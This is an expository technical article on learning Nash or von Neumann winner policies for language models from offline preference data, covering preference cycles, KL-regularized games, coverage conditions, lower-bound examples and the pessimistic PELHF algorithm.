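# Pessimism and Coverage for Learning Nash Policies from Offline Preference Data

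## Preference games and learning from a fixed dataset

A preference game is a two-player game in which both players answer the same prompt and a person judges whose answer is better. Researchers use such games to describe how a large language model should learn from human comparisons. Each player chooses a *policy*, which assigns a probability to every possible response to each prompt. The aim is to find a policy that wins at least half the time against any other. Often the learner has only a fixed set of comparisons that people made earlier between responses written by some other model. Learning theorists study what can be guaranteed from such a set. The guarantees depend on which responses the comparisons include, which theorists call coverage, and on how the learner treats responses that are rare or missing. The standard advice is to be pessimistic about those responses.

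### Scores and preferences

Most language models have learned human preferences through a numerical score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model that gives each response a single number. They then train the language model to earn a high reward without straying far from its starting point. Developers usually relate rewards to comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, which works like the Elo ratings of chess players. If R(a) is the reward of response a, people prefer a to b with probability σ(R(a) − R(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred; a response with a one-point lead has a 73% chance. Giving each response one number also puts all responses in a single order, so if people usually prefer A to B and B to C, the model must predict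 that they usually prefer A to C. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists this forced transitivity as the decisive drawback of such models, since real feedback may contain cycles.

A general preference function drops the score. P(a, b) is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response a to response b for a given prompt, and the only requirement is that P(a, b) and P(b, a) add up to 1. The mathematics is tidier with the margin

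ℓ(a, b) = 2P(a, b) − 1,

which runs from −1 (b always wins) through 0 (an even contest) to 1 (a always wins) and changes sign when a and b swap places. For two policies π and π′, ℓ(π, π′) is the average margin when each draws its response at random.

Cycles can arise even when each person's preferences are consistent. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* with three raters and three responses. The first rater ranks the responses 3, 1, 2 from best to worst, the second ranks them 2, 3, 1, and the third ranks them 1, 2, 3. Two of the three raters then prefer response 1 to 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1.

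It is less clear how often this happens, though it seems to be unusual in elections. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) cites a review of 37 empirical studies which concluded that majority cycles can occur but are probably not widespread. It also cites a simulation with 15 voters in which some option beat every other option in 98% of cases when there were three options, but in only 59% when there were fifty. A language model has vastly more than fifty possible responses, but most of them are gibberish that would lose to any sensible response, so elections are a poor guide to how often cycles occur among a model's responses.

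Another argument for the preference function is practical and has little to do with cycles. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, trained a Bradley–Terry reward model and a preference model from the same LLaMA3-8B checkpoint on the same data. On the reasoning questions of a standard test, the preference model picked the better response 94.8% of the time and the reward model 87.8%. Their scores were within two points of each other in the other categories. The preference model may have done better on reasoning because it processes both responses together.

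### A cycle worked through

Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 80% of the time. The margins of each row against each column are:

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| B | −0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0 |

Every row has a negative entry, so a policy that always gives the same answer loses to some other answer. A loses to C, B loses to A, and C loses to B.

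(These numbers require some raters who do contradict themselves. A person with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so among consistent people the three percentages add up to at most 200. Here they add up to 210.)

A policy that mixes the responses can do better. A *von Neumann winner* is a policy, possibly random, whose average margin against every opponent is at least 0. It is enough to check opponents that always give the same response, because any other opponent's result is an average of those. In this game the von Neumann winner plays A with probability 1/6, B with probability 1/2 and C with probability 1/3:

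- against A, its margin is 1/2 × (−0.4) + 1/3 × 0.6 = −0.2 + 0.2 = 0;
- against B, it is 1/6 × 0.4 + 1/3 × (−0.2) = 0.067 − 0.067 = 0;
- against C, it is 1/6 × (−0.6) + 1/2 × 0.2 = −0.1 + 0.1 = 0.

No opponent gains an advantage over the Nash mix. In a cycle of three, each response gets a weight proportional to the margin between the other two. B gets half the probability despite its rather poor record because C beats A by a wide margin and only B beats C. A mix of just two responses would fail, since the stronger of the two would beat the mix.

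A von Neumann winner always exists when the number of responses is finite. This follows from von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In these games, the highest average margin the first player can guarantee equals the lowest average margin to which the second player can limit the first. A preference game is unchanged when the players swap roles, so this shared value must be 0, and a policy that guarantees 0 is a von Neumann winner.

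A Bradley–Terry fit to the same preferences gives a different answer, which depends on how often each response appears in the data. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting reward reproduces each response's average win rate against the responses in the data. If the data contain A, B and C equally often, C has the highest average win rate and so the highest reward. A policy that maximizes reward will always answer C, and will lose to B 60% of the time. Now suppose the preferences stay the same, but the *data policy*, the model that wrote the compared responses, produces B 60% of the time and A and C 20% each. The average win rates become 56% for A, 48% for B and 50% for C. A now has the highest reward, although it loses to C 80% of the time.

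The function P does not depend on the data policy, and Munos and colleagues count this as an advantage of learning P directly. They add that the advantage holds only in the ideal case. With a finite dataset, the estimate of P(a, b) is only as good as the data near that pair.

### Where the idea comes from

Social choice theorists had this idea first. The Marquis de Condorcet saw in the eighteenth century that majorities can cycle, which leaves an election without an option that beats all the others (a *Condorcet winner*). In 1965, the French mathematician Germain Kreweras suggested using a lottery over the options when there is no such winner. Fishburn (1984), in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*, independently developed this into a voting procedure that computes from the ballots a lottery the electorate likes at least as well as every other lottery, then draws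 the winner from it. Brandl and colleagues point out that Kreweras used only the sign of each majority margin, whereas Fishburn also used its size. If only the signs count, the A/B/C cycle is the same game as rock-paper-scissors, and each response gets probability one third.

Social choice theorists call these lotteries maximal lotteries, and economists, political scientists and computer scientists have rediscovered them several times. Brandl and colleagues proved that maximal lotteries are the only method, within a broad class, that meets two requirements. First, if two groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, they must also choose it when they vote together. Second, if someone adds variants of one option to the ballot, the other options must keep their probabilities, and the variants must divide their joint share as they would in a contest among themselves. The proof described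 the electorate as fractions of an abstract whole, and Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, extended it to finite numbers of voters. The second requirement seems especially apt for language models, which can phrase one answer in many ways.

*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) introduced the name "von Neumann winner". In a dueling bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks two options, such as two rankings of search results, and observes only which one the user prefers. Most earlier work had assumed that a Condorcet winner exists, which regularly fails to hold in practice. The paper drops this assumption and adds context, such as the user's query, by treating whole policies as the options. This gives a very large table with a row and a column for every policy, in which each entry is the average margin of one policy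 against another. The minimax theorem applies to this table just as it does to the table for A, B and C. In one of the paper's two settings, the learner first collects duels and then settles on a policy. This is close to learning from a fixed dataset, except that the learner still chooses which duels to hold.

According to the *Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues were the first to pursue this goal in learning from human feedback, in 2023. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player gains by switching alone. In a preference game, a von Neumann winner playing against itself is a Nash equilibrium. Munos and colleagues introduced the version for language models with a KL penalty and named it *Nash learning from human feedback*. They tested the method on text summarization, with another language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. Their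 best variant won 59.8% of its comparisons with a reward-based baseline. They caution that this doesn't show which method is better, because the two pipelines used different learned preference models and had not been tuned for a fair comparison. Their theory takes the preference function as given. Ye and colleagues studied how to learn it, both with live queries and from an existing dataset.

### The KL-regularized game

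In practice, developers seldom aim for the pure von Neumann winner. A learned preference function tends to be accurate for responses like those in its training data and unreliable elsewhere, and the model that developers start from may be one they already know to be safe. So they tie both players to a *reference policy* π_ref, typically that starting model. It may or may not be the same as the data policy. The tie is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

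KL(π‖π_ref) = the average of log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) over responses a drawn from π.

It is 0 when the two policies agree and grows as π puts its weight on responses that the reference rarely gives. The payoff of the regularized game is

J(π, π′) = ℓ(π, π′) − (1/η) KL(π‖π_ref) + (1/η) KL(π′‖π_ref),

averaged over prompts. The first player picks π to make J large, and the second picks π′ to make it small. Each thus pays for its own distance from the reference. The number η sets the price: a large η makes departures cheap, so it means weak regularization. This is the form that Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, use. Munos and colleagues and Ye and colleagues put P in place of ℓ. Since ℓ = 2P − 1, their games are the same as this one with η half as large.

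Without the KL terms, a game can have many equilibria. If people are indifferent among all responses, for instance, every policy is a von Neumann winner. The KL terms make the first player's payoff strictly concave against any given opponent, so only one policy maximizes it. In games where one player's gain is the other's loss, equilibrium policies are interchangeable. Two different equilibrium policies for the first player would therefore both be best replies to the same opponent, which strict concavity rules out, so the equilibrium is unique. Swapping the players only changes the sign of J, so swapping the two equilibrium policies gives another equilibrium. By uniqueness it must be the same pair, so both players use the same policy, π*.

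The highest point of the dome has an explicit formula. The best response to an opponent π′ is

π(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(η · ℓ(a, π′)) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a *softmax*: start from the reference, then multiply each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its margin against the opponent. The equilibrium is the policy that is its own best response. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, describe this equation as the target of every algorithm in the field.

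A response with probability 0 under the reference keeps probability 0. Because a margin is at most 1, no response can become more than e^(2η) times as likely as it was under the reference. Zhang and colleagues use this bound in their proofs. The factor is about 7 at η = 1 and nearly 500 million at η = 10, so a value of η that looks moderate can impose almost no restraint.

The table below shows the equilibrium for the A/B/C cycle when the reference plays each response one third of the time. The last column gives the win rate of the strongest opponent that can ignore the KL terms.

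| η | A | B | C | Strongest opponent wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 32% | 38% | 55.9% |
| 10 | 16% | 42% | 41% | 50.8% |
| 100 | 16% | 49% | 34% | 50.2% |
| no KL terms | 17% | 50% | 33% | 50% |

At η = 1, both players stay close to the reference, so a response's win rate against the reference matters most, and C has the highest. As η grows, opponents can concentrate on particular responses, and playing B to counter C becomes more valuable. An opponent can beat the regularized equilibrium in the unregularized game, by an amount that shrinks as η grows.

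To measure how far a pair of policies lies from equilibrium, theorists use the *duality gap*:

gap(π₁, π₂) = max over π of J(π, π₂) − min over π′ of J(π₁, π′).

The duality gap is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other player's policy stays fixed. It is never negative, and it is 0 exactly at equilibrium. If both players always answer C in the game without KL terms, each could gain a margin of 0.2 by switching to B, so the gap is 0.4. If both always answer A, the gap is 1.2. Some theorems bound only one player's shortfall. Ye and colleagues show that this also bounds the duality gap, which is at most 2ε when both players use a policy whose shortfall is at most ε.

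### Finding the equilibrium by self-play

The softmax formula does not solve the game on its own, because the equilibrium policy appears on both sides of the equation. Jumping from best response to best response may not help either. Without KL terms, the best reply to A is C, the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A again. Self-play by *mirror descent* takes smaller steps. It starts at the reference policy and in round t computes

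π_{t+1}(a) ∝ π_t(a)^(1 − α/η) · π_ref(a)^(α/η) · exp(α · ℓ(a, π_t)),

where ∝ means "proportional to" and α is a step size between 0 and η. The first factor retains part of the current policy, the second pulls it back toward the reference, and the third favors responses that beat the current policy. At α = η the first factor drops out and the step becomes a full best response. In the A/B/C game with a uniform reference, C gains first, because it does best against an even mix. As C becomes more common, B's margin improves.

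The game is symmetric and both players start from the reference policy, so their updates coincide and one policy can play against itself. Horwitz and colleagues stress how much this saves over updating two policies when each is a model with billions of parameters.

The KL terms also help self-play converge. Without them, ordinary self-play can circle the equilibrium forever, and only the average of all past policies converges, which would mean storing a long series of language models. Zhang and colleagues prove that with the KL terms, the latest policy converges if the step size shrinks as 2η/(t + 2). After T rounds, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy, summed over both players, is at most 16η²/(T + 1). At η = 10, this bound takes about 16,000 rounds to fall to 0.1, though actual progress may well be faster. Published variants include Nash-MD, from Munos and colleagues,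 which plays against a blend of the current policy and the reference. Developers can't list every response a real language model could give and multiply its probability, so they approximate these algorithms by sampling responses and taking gradient steps.

### The offline problem

Everything so far has taken P as known. In the offline problem, the learner has to estimate it from n records. Each record holds a prompt from some fixed distribution, two responses a and b from the data policies, and a label that is 1 with probability P(a, b) and 0 otherwise. A single label carries little information. If 60% of people prefer B to C, 40% of the labels comparing them will favor C on average. The learner cannot collect more comparisons, even if the records contain none between B and C. It still has to produce a policy with a small duality gap under the true preferences.

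Without an assumption connecting the pairs in the data to the pairs outside it, a comparison of A with B would reveal nothing about any other pair. The usual assumption is *realizability*, which means that the true preference function belongs to the class of candidate functions given to the learner. In practice, this class is whatever a certain neural network can represent, and it may not contain the true function. Proofs generally assume that the class is finite. The error bounds depend on its size only through its logarithm, and standard techniques extend the results to infinite classes.

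The natural method is to find the candidate preference model that best fits the labels, then compute the equilibrium of the game it defines. Ye and colleagues explain why this tends to go wrong. A finite dataset cannot give accurate estimates for every prompt and every pair of responses, and optimization favors responses for which the estimates are too high. This leads to *overoptimization*, in which the policy improves under the learned preferences but gets worse under the true ones.

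In the A/B/C game, three labels can be enough to make the estimated equilibrium wrong. If the dataset has thousands of comparisons of A with B and of C with A, but only three of B with C, there is about a 6% chance that all three raters choose C. If the estimates are simply the observed frequencies, C then beats A 80% of the time and B 100% of the time. Always answering C is therefore the unique equilibrium of the estimated game without KL terms, but in the true game that policy loses to B 60% of the time. The two-step method treats both estimates alike, even though the 80% is based on thousands of labels and the 100% on only three.

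In reward-based offline learning, the standard remedy is pessimism. The learner scores each policy by the lowest reward that is plausible given the data, then chooses the policy with the highest score. Zhang and colleagues note that the data need to cover only the best policy in this setting. With that coverage, the best policy's score is close to its true reward, and the chosen policy's score is at least as high. With high probability, every policy's true reward is at least its score, so the chosen policy performs nearly as well as the best one.

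## Why covering the best policy is not enough

Covering the best policy is enough in reward-based learning, but not in preference games, whatever method the learner uses. Even if half the responses in the data come from the von Neumann winner, and the dataset grows without limit, the learner may be unable to identify the winner. A policy is a winner only if no opponent beats it, and a response that beats it may never appear in the data.

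### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, a, b and c. The data policy gives a half the time, b half the time, and never c. People have no preference between a and b, so each wins about half of their comparisons. The learner knows that one of two preference functions is the true one:

- in world 1, people prefer a to c 75% of the time and always prefer c to b;
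- in world 2, people prefer b to c 75% of the time and always prefer c to a.

On the margin scale, ℓ(a, c) = 0.5 and ℓ(b, c) = −1 in world 1, while ℓ(a, c) = −1 and ℓ(b, c) = 0.5 in world 2.

Always answering a is a von Neumann winner in world 1, because a ties with b and beats c. Always answering b is a von Neumann winner in world 2, because b ties with a and beats c. In both worlds, the winner supplies half the responses in the data. But both worlds produce the same records, which only compare a with b and are equally likely to favor either one, so collecting more of them gives no information about c.

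The learner therefore has to settle on one policy for both worlds. If that policy gives the three responses with probabilities p_a, p_b and p_c, and both players use it, the duality gap in world 1 (without KL terms) is

2 · max(0.5 p_c, p_b − 0.5 p_a).

The first term in the brackets is the margin of an opponent who always answers a, and the second is the margin of an opponent who always answers c. Always answering b gains an opponent nothing. For world 2, swap p_a and p_b. Some candidate policies do as follows:

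| Policy | Gap in world 1 | Gap in world 2 |
|---|---|---|
| always a | 0 | 2 |
| always b | 2 | 0 |
| always c | 1 | 1 |
| a and b, half each | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a, b and c, a third each | 0.33 | 0.33 |

No policy can do better than the last row in both worlds. Suppose a policy kept both gaps below 1/3. Then p_b − 0.5 p_a and p_a − 0.5 p_b would both be below 1/6. Adding them gives 0.5(p_a + p_b) < 1/3, so a and b would together have probability less than 2/3, and c would have more than 1/3. An opponent in world 1 who always answers a would then have a margin above 1/6, so the gap in that world would exceed 1/3, contradicting the assumption.

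The safest policy answers c a third of the time, even though nobody has rated c and no winning policy in either world uses it. Answering c some of the time reduces the advantage of an opponent who always answers c, because c ties with itself.

This learner also knows far more than a real one would, because only two preference functions are possible. If c could have any margin against a and b, the best guarantee would worsen from 1/3 to 1, and the learner would have to answer c half the time to achieve it. However, very little of the right data would solve the problem. Five comparisons of a with c would help more here than any number of comparisons of a with b, because c wins every comparison with a in world 2 but would win five in a row only about 0.1% of the time in world 1.

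This example can't occur if preferences come from a scalar reward. If a and b tie, they have the same reward, so c must do equally well against both and can't lose to a while beating b. The unseen response c might still have a higher reward than a and b, but then c is the best policy, and the data don't cover it. If the data do cover the best policy, then a and b are both best, and the learner can pick either. In the game, by contrast, which of a and b is the winner depends on how they do against c, even though c should never be given as a response.

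### Three ways to measure coverage

Theorists usually measure coverage by comparing how often a policy gives a response with how often the data policy gives it. Take a single prompt, let μ(a) be the probability that the data policy gives response a, and suppose that both responses in each record are independent draws from μ. With π* for the equilibrium policy, the three standard coefficients are:

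- **single-policy coverage:** C(π*) = max over a of π*(a) / μ(a);
- **unilateral coverage:** C_uni = max over π, a and b of π*(a) π(b) / (μ(a) μ(b));
- **all-policy coverage:** C_all = max over π and a of π(a) / μ(a).

With many prompts, each coefficient is its largest value over all prompts. A lower coefficient means better coverage. A policy identical to the data policy has a coefficient of 1, and a policy that uses a response missing from the data has an infinite one. "Unilateral" refers to pairs of policies in which one player stays at the equilibrium while the other may switch to any policy.

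Suppose there are four responses, which the data policy gives with frequencies 0.5, 0.3, 0.19 and 0.01, and the winner always gives the first. The single-policy coefficient is 1/0.5 = 2. The all-policy coefficient is 1/0.01 = 100, because some policy always gives the rarest response. The unilateral coefficient is 1/(0.5 × 0.01) = 200. Out of 10,000 records, about 2,500 would uselessly compare the winner's response with itself, and only about 100 would compare it with the rarest response.

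The maximum ratio is a strict measure because one rare response can determine it. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) also uses an average, which weights each response's ratio by how often the policy gives that response. A policy that gives the first response 90% of the time and the fourth 10% of the time has a maximum ratio of 10 but an average ratio of only 2.6. For reward-based learning, the paper describes a guarantee in terms of single-policy coverage as the gold standard. Under such a guarantee, the learned policy performs at least nearly as well as any policy the data cover well, including the model that produced the data. Methods without pessimism typically need all-policy coverage instead.

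Density ratios ignore the possibility that a model can generalize. If every candidate preference function that fits the data also agrees about some missing pair, the learner doesn't need to see that pair. The D² divergence takes this into account. For a class of candidate functions, its value at a pair of responses is

D²(a, b) = max over candidates g and h of (g(a, b) − h(a, b))² / (the average of (g(a′, b′) − h(a′, b′))² over prompts and pairs in the data).

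The numerator measures how much two candidates differ on this pair, and the denominator measures how much they differ on the data. When D² is small, candidates that differ little on the data must also differ little on this pair. In *Beyond Pessimism*, Zhang and colleagues define unilateral coverage as a bound on the average of D² when one response comes from the equilibrium policy and the other from any policy. The single-policy version draws both responses from the equilibrium policy, and the all-policy version draws them from any two policies.

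If the class contains every possible preference function, D² for the first and fourth of the four responses above is 100. This is half the density ratio of 200, because a record comparing a with b also counts as a comparison of b with a. A narrower class can reduce D² much more. Suppose the data contain only comparisons of a with b and of a with c, in equal numbers. If any preferences are possible, D² is infinite at the missing pair (b, c). If every candidate's margin is a difference of two scores, s(a) − s(b), then D² at (b, c) is 4, because the scores of b and c relative to a also determine their scores relative to each other. In the two-world example, even a class with two members doesn't help, because the candidates agree on all the data and differ by 1.5 at (a, c), so D² is infinite there.

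Ye and colleagues use a less strict coefficient in their offline guarantee. It compares candidate preference functions only with the best-fitting one, and it averages their errors over prompts and responses before squaring, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. It still takes the worst case over every opponent of the equilibrium policy, and they liken it to unilateral coverage.

### The weakest condition that always works

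Unilateral coverage comes from work on *Markov games*, in which two players choose moves at the same time over several steps, and their moves affect the situation they face next. A preference game is a special case with only one step, in which the prompt is the situation and the responses are the moves. Cui and Du (2022) asked in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* how little a dataset can cover and still allow a learner to find the equilibrium.

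The negative result uses two small games with the same payoffs in three of the four cells. The first player picks a row and wants a high payoff, and the second player picks a column and wants a low one.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Bottom | 0 in game 1, 1 in game 2 | 0.75 |

The equilibrium is Top and Left in game 1, and Bottom and Right in game 2. The data contain the three shared cells equally often and never contain Bottom and Left. A learner can't tell the games apart, and any strategies it outputs have a duality gap of at least 0.25 in at least one of them. If both players choose each action with probability 1/2, the gap is exactly 0.25 in both games.

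In each game, these data cover the equilibrium and one of the two cells that a player could reach by deviating alone. Cui and Du's theorem therefore rules out more than single-policy coverage, because it shows that a learner can fail when the data miss a single unilateral deviation and cover all the others well. Cui and Du conclude that no condition weaker than covering every unilateral deviation is enough.

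Zhang and colleagues call unilateral coverage necessary, and it is for a guarantee that has to hold in every game. But a particular game may be solvable with less, as with tied responses under a scalar reward, where the missing comparisons can't change which policy is best. Cui and Du also note that there could be other minimal conditions, neither stronger nor weaker than theirs.

Cui and Du also proved that unilateral coverage is sufficient. Their algorithm lowers each estimated payoff for the first player by an amount that shrinks as the data on that pair of moves grow, and then solves the resulting game. For the second player, who wants low payoffs, it raises the estimates. In a preference game, an unseen pair would get the lowest possible margin, so a policy can score well only if the data show that it does not lose by much to any opponent. Under unilateral coverage, the data show this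 for the equilibrium policy. Its worst estimated margin is close to the true value of 0, and the policy that the algorithm picks scores at least as well.

For a one-step game with one prompt, the resulting duality gap is at most about √(C_uni · A · B / n), ignoring logarithms, where A and B are the numbers of moves open to each player and n is the size of the dataset. This bound is reasonable for a board game with a few moves but useless for a language model, whose possible responses far outnumber the examples in any dataset. Cui and Du left open whether the factor A · B can be avoided. Ye and colleagues' bound for preference games avoids it by relying on realizability.

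### The same limit for preference games

In a preference game, the margin ℓ changes sign when the players swap moves, a property called skew symmetry. The payoffs in Cui and Du's two games lack this property, so those games can't be preference games. Skew symmetry gives the learner extra information, because each observed pair of moves also provides data on the same pair in reverse order. Preference games could therefore conceivably have needed less coverage than games in general.

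With two responses and independently drawn pairs, covering the best policy is enough. The only unknown is ℓ(a, b). If either response could be the winner and the data cover the winner in both cases, then both responses appear in the data and are eventually compared with each other. A counterexample therefore needs at least a third response, one that is missing from the data and performs differently against the other two.

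Huang and colleagues built one with four responses. The data contain a and b, half each, and a, b and c all tie with one another. The two worlds differ only in how the unseen response d fares:

- in world 1, d ties with a, always beats b and always loses to c;
- in world 2, d ties with b and always beats both a and c.

Always answering a is a winner in world 1, and always answering b is a winner in world 2. The paper's Theorem 7.1 states that for any algorithm and any number of records, the expected duality gap is at least 1/8 in one of the two worlds. This holds even though the winner's density ratio is at most 2 and the learner knows that the true preference function is one of two, so more computing power or a better-chosen class of candidates would not help.

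The figure of 1/8 comes from a general-purpose inequality and is lower than necessary. If a policy gives the four responses probabilities p_a, p_b, p_c and p_d, its gap is 2 · max(p_d, p_b − p_c) in world 1 and 2(p_a + p_c) in world 2. The first gap is at least p_d + p_b − p_c, so the two gaps add up to at least 1 + p_a. Every policy therefore has a gap of at least 1/2 in one of the two worlds.

This example and the three-response example both rely on a game without KL terms and a response that the data policy never gives. If the data policy were also the reference policy in a KL-regularized game, neither player could use that response. In the three-response example, only a and b would remain, and since they tie, there would be nothing to learn. So these examples don't show that every KL-regularized game has the same problem.

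A language model, though, usually gives almost every response some probability, so learning is no longer impossible but can take a lot of data. If c appears with a small frequency ε in the three-response example, about a fraction ε of the records compare a with c, and the learner needs about 5/ε records to collect five such comparisons. That is 500 records if c makes up 1% of the responses, and 5 billion if it is one response in a billion. The learner needs this many records even if the winner never gives c.

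### Independent and joint pairs

Unilateral coverage sounds like a compromise between covering one policy and covering all of them. But when both responses in a record are independent draws from the same model, it isn't much of one. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, point this out in an appendix. REBEL is a training algorithm that repeatedly fits the policy to differences in reward, and the appendix extends its analysis to general preferences. The relation is

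C_all ≤ C_uni ≤ C_all².

For a single prompt, the unilateral coefficient is the winner's coefficient multiplied by the all-policy coefficient, C_all. The winner's coefficient is at least 1 because the winner's probabilities and the data policy's both sum to 1, so the winner can't assign every response a lower probability than the data policy does. It is at most C_all because C_all is the maximum over all policies, including the winner.

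With frequencies of 0.5, 0.3, 0.19 and 0.01, the unilateral coefficient was 2 × 100 = 200. If the winner always gave the rarest response instead, it would be 100 × 100 = 10,000. Gao and colleagues call the two conditions equivalent, which is true in the sense that their coefficients are either both finite or both infinite, but the conditions can require very different amounts of data. Under independent sampling, good unilateral coverage still requires the data to include every response that an opponent might give.

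Gao and colleagues conjectured that learning from general preferences requires stronger coverage than learning from rewards. Huang and colleagues, including several members of the same team, later confirmed part of this by proving that covering only the winner isn't enough. They didn't prove that the data must cover every policy, and they give a guarantee under the weaker condition that the data cover a good enough reply to the learned policy.

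Unilateral coverage becomes a real compromise when the two responses in a record are not independent. Let ν(a, b) be the probability that a record compares a with b. The unilateral coefficient is the maximum of π*(a) π(b) / ν(a, b). Suppose every record compares the first of the four responses, which is the winner, with one of the other three, chosen at random. The winner does not need to be compared with itself, so the coefficient is 3. Most pairs never occur in these data, so the data could not meet a requirement to cover every pair, but unilateral coverage only requires each of the other responses to be compared with the winner.

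Something like this would happen if a developer compared the answers of many models with those of one strong model. But the strong model has to be close to the equilibrium, which nobody knows beforehand. If it is, the data will show that it does at least about as well as everything else. If it isn't, the data may show that some response beats it but include little about what beats that response.

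The advantage of joint sampling also shrinks when the winner is a mixture, because the data must then compare every response in the mixture with every opponent. In the A/B/C cycle, the winner uses all three responses, so unilateral coverage requires all three pairs. This is why a shortage of comparisons between B and C was so damaging.

Joint sampling can also make matters worse. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of two games with two moves per player. In the first game, the payoff is 0.5 if the players make matching moves, 1 if only the maximizing player makes the first move, and 0 if only the minimizing player does. The second game swaps the 1 and the 0. The data contain only matching moves, so every observed payoff is 0.5 in both games. At equilibrium, both players make the first move in the first game and the second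 move in the second game. The data cover the equilibrium in both games, yet any output has a gap of at least 0.5 in one of them.

These payoffs are also valid preference probabilities, with one response always beating the other. Under this interpretation, the dataset compares each response only with itself. Sampling the two responses in each pair independently would soon have produced the missing comparison.

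### Preferences in games with several agents

In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' own setting, each record compares two complete plays of a game, and each player says which play was better for that player. Every player's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a reward that depends on what all the players do, so the result doesn't depend on cyclic preferences. A scalar reward avoids the problem in ordinary language-model training because the reward of a response doesn't depend on an opponent. When the reward does depend on an opponent, covering the equilibrium is again not enough, even though each player has a consistent reward function.

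Like Cui and Du, they show that an algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium with unilateral coverage, here for any number of players. It picks the policies with the smallest pessimistic estimate of what the players could gain by deviating. They note that this algorithm isn't computationally efficient, so they tested the role of coverage with more practical methods.

The clearest results come from Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook together in a small grid-world kitchen. The researchers simulated the preference labels from the game's scores and kept the dataset at 960 plays while changing its mix. With their main method, the average scores were:

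| Plays in the dataset | Average score |
|---|---|
| all by experts | 3 |
| 75% by experts, 25% random | 35 |
| 50% by experts, 25% random, 25% by an expert with a weaker partner | 222 |
| 25% each: experts, random, an expert with a weaker partner, two weaker agents | 239 |

Replacing a quarter of the data with plays in which only one agent departs from expert behavior raised the score from 35 to 222. The same change raised a second learning method's score from 50 to 215. These gains fit the theory, but results from the other games supported it less. In a communication game, adding random plays to the expert data helped a lot, but also adding plays with one weaker agent brought no further gain under the main method. In a game where agents spread out over landmarks, the mix of data made almost no difference. In a chase game, where agents must move precisely, the share of expert play mattered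 more than variety.

These experiments do not directly test unilateral coverage. In Overcooked the agents share a goal, and the researchers measured the team's score rather than how much an opponent could exploit the team. They also found that a reward model trained only on expert plays could collapse and give almost no useful signal, presumably because it had seen too few bad plays to learn what makes a good one. This collapse could explain much of the improvement from more varied data, even in a game with no opponents.

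## The case for pessimism over all plausible preference functions

The plug-in method fits a preference model and solves the game it defines. Even with good unilateral coverage, this can fail badly, because the dataset may contain few comparisons that don't involve the equilibrium policy. Ye and colleagues propose an algorithm called Pessimistic Equilibrium Learning from Human Feedback (PELHF), which judges each policy by the worst result it could get against any opponent, under any preference function that fits the data reasonably well.

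### One lucky label

Suppose there are three responses, S, T and U. People are evenly split between S and T, prefer S to U 55% of the time, and prefer U to T 80% of the time. The policy that always answers S is a von Neumann winner. The dataset has 10,000 comparisons of S with T, 10,000 of S with U, and only one of T with U. The dataset has excellent unilateral coverage, with a coefficient of about 2.

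Suppose S wins 49.5% of its comparisons with T, which is an ordinary sampling error, and the one person who compared T with U preferred T. If we use the observed frequencies as estimates, T narrowly beats S and always beats U. Always answering T is then the only equilibrium of the estimated game without KL terms, but in the true game this policy loses to U 80% of the time. S wins less than half of its comparisons with T in about half of all datasets, and the single comparison between T and U favors T a fifth of the time, so both happen in about 10% of datasets.

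### The algorithm

PELHF has four steps:

1. Find the candidate preference function P̂ that gives the observed labels the highest probability (the maximum likelihood fit).
2. Form the version space, which contains every candidate P whose squared differences from P̂, added up over the n compared pairs, come to at most log(|𝒫|/δ). Here |𝒫| is the number of candidates in the class and δ is the risk of failure that the learner accepts.
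3. Give each policy π a score, which is the lowest value of P(π, π′) − (1/η) KL(π‖π_ref) + (1/η) KL(π′‖π_ref) over all opponents π′ and all P in the version space.
4. Output the policy with the highest score.

The threshold in step 2 is just large enough for the version space to contain the true preference function with probability at least 1 − δ. The probability that a given wrong candidate fits the labels better than the true function shrinks exponentially with the candidate's squared distance from the true function on the data. A larger class makes it more likely that some wrong candidate fits better, but the threshold only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

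In the S/T/U example, suppose the class has a million candidates, some with extreme win rates, and δ is 5%. The threshold is then log(20,000,000), or about 16.8. S and T have 10,000 comparisons, so a candidate can differ from the fit on that pair by at most √(16.8/10,000) = 0.041, and S might beat T as little as 45.4% of the time. T and U have only one comparison, which imposes no limit, so T might lose to U every time.

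Always answering T therefore scores 0, while always answering S scores 0.454. A policy that answers S 90% of the time and T 10% of the time scores highest, at about 0.459. In the true game, no opponent beats this mixture more than half the time, so PELHF finds a von Neumann winner from the same data on which the plug-in method failed.

### The guarantee

Ye and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the payoff that PELHF's policy secures against its strongest opponent falls short of the equilibrium payoff by at most

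4β√(C/n), where β² = 2 log(|𝒫|/δ).

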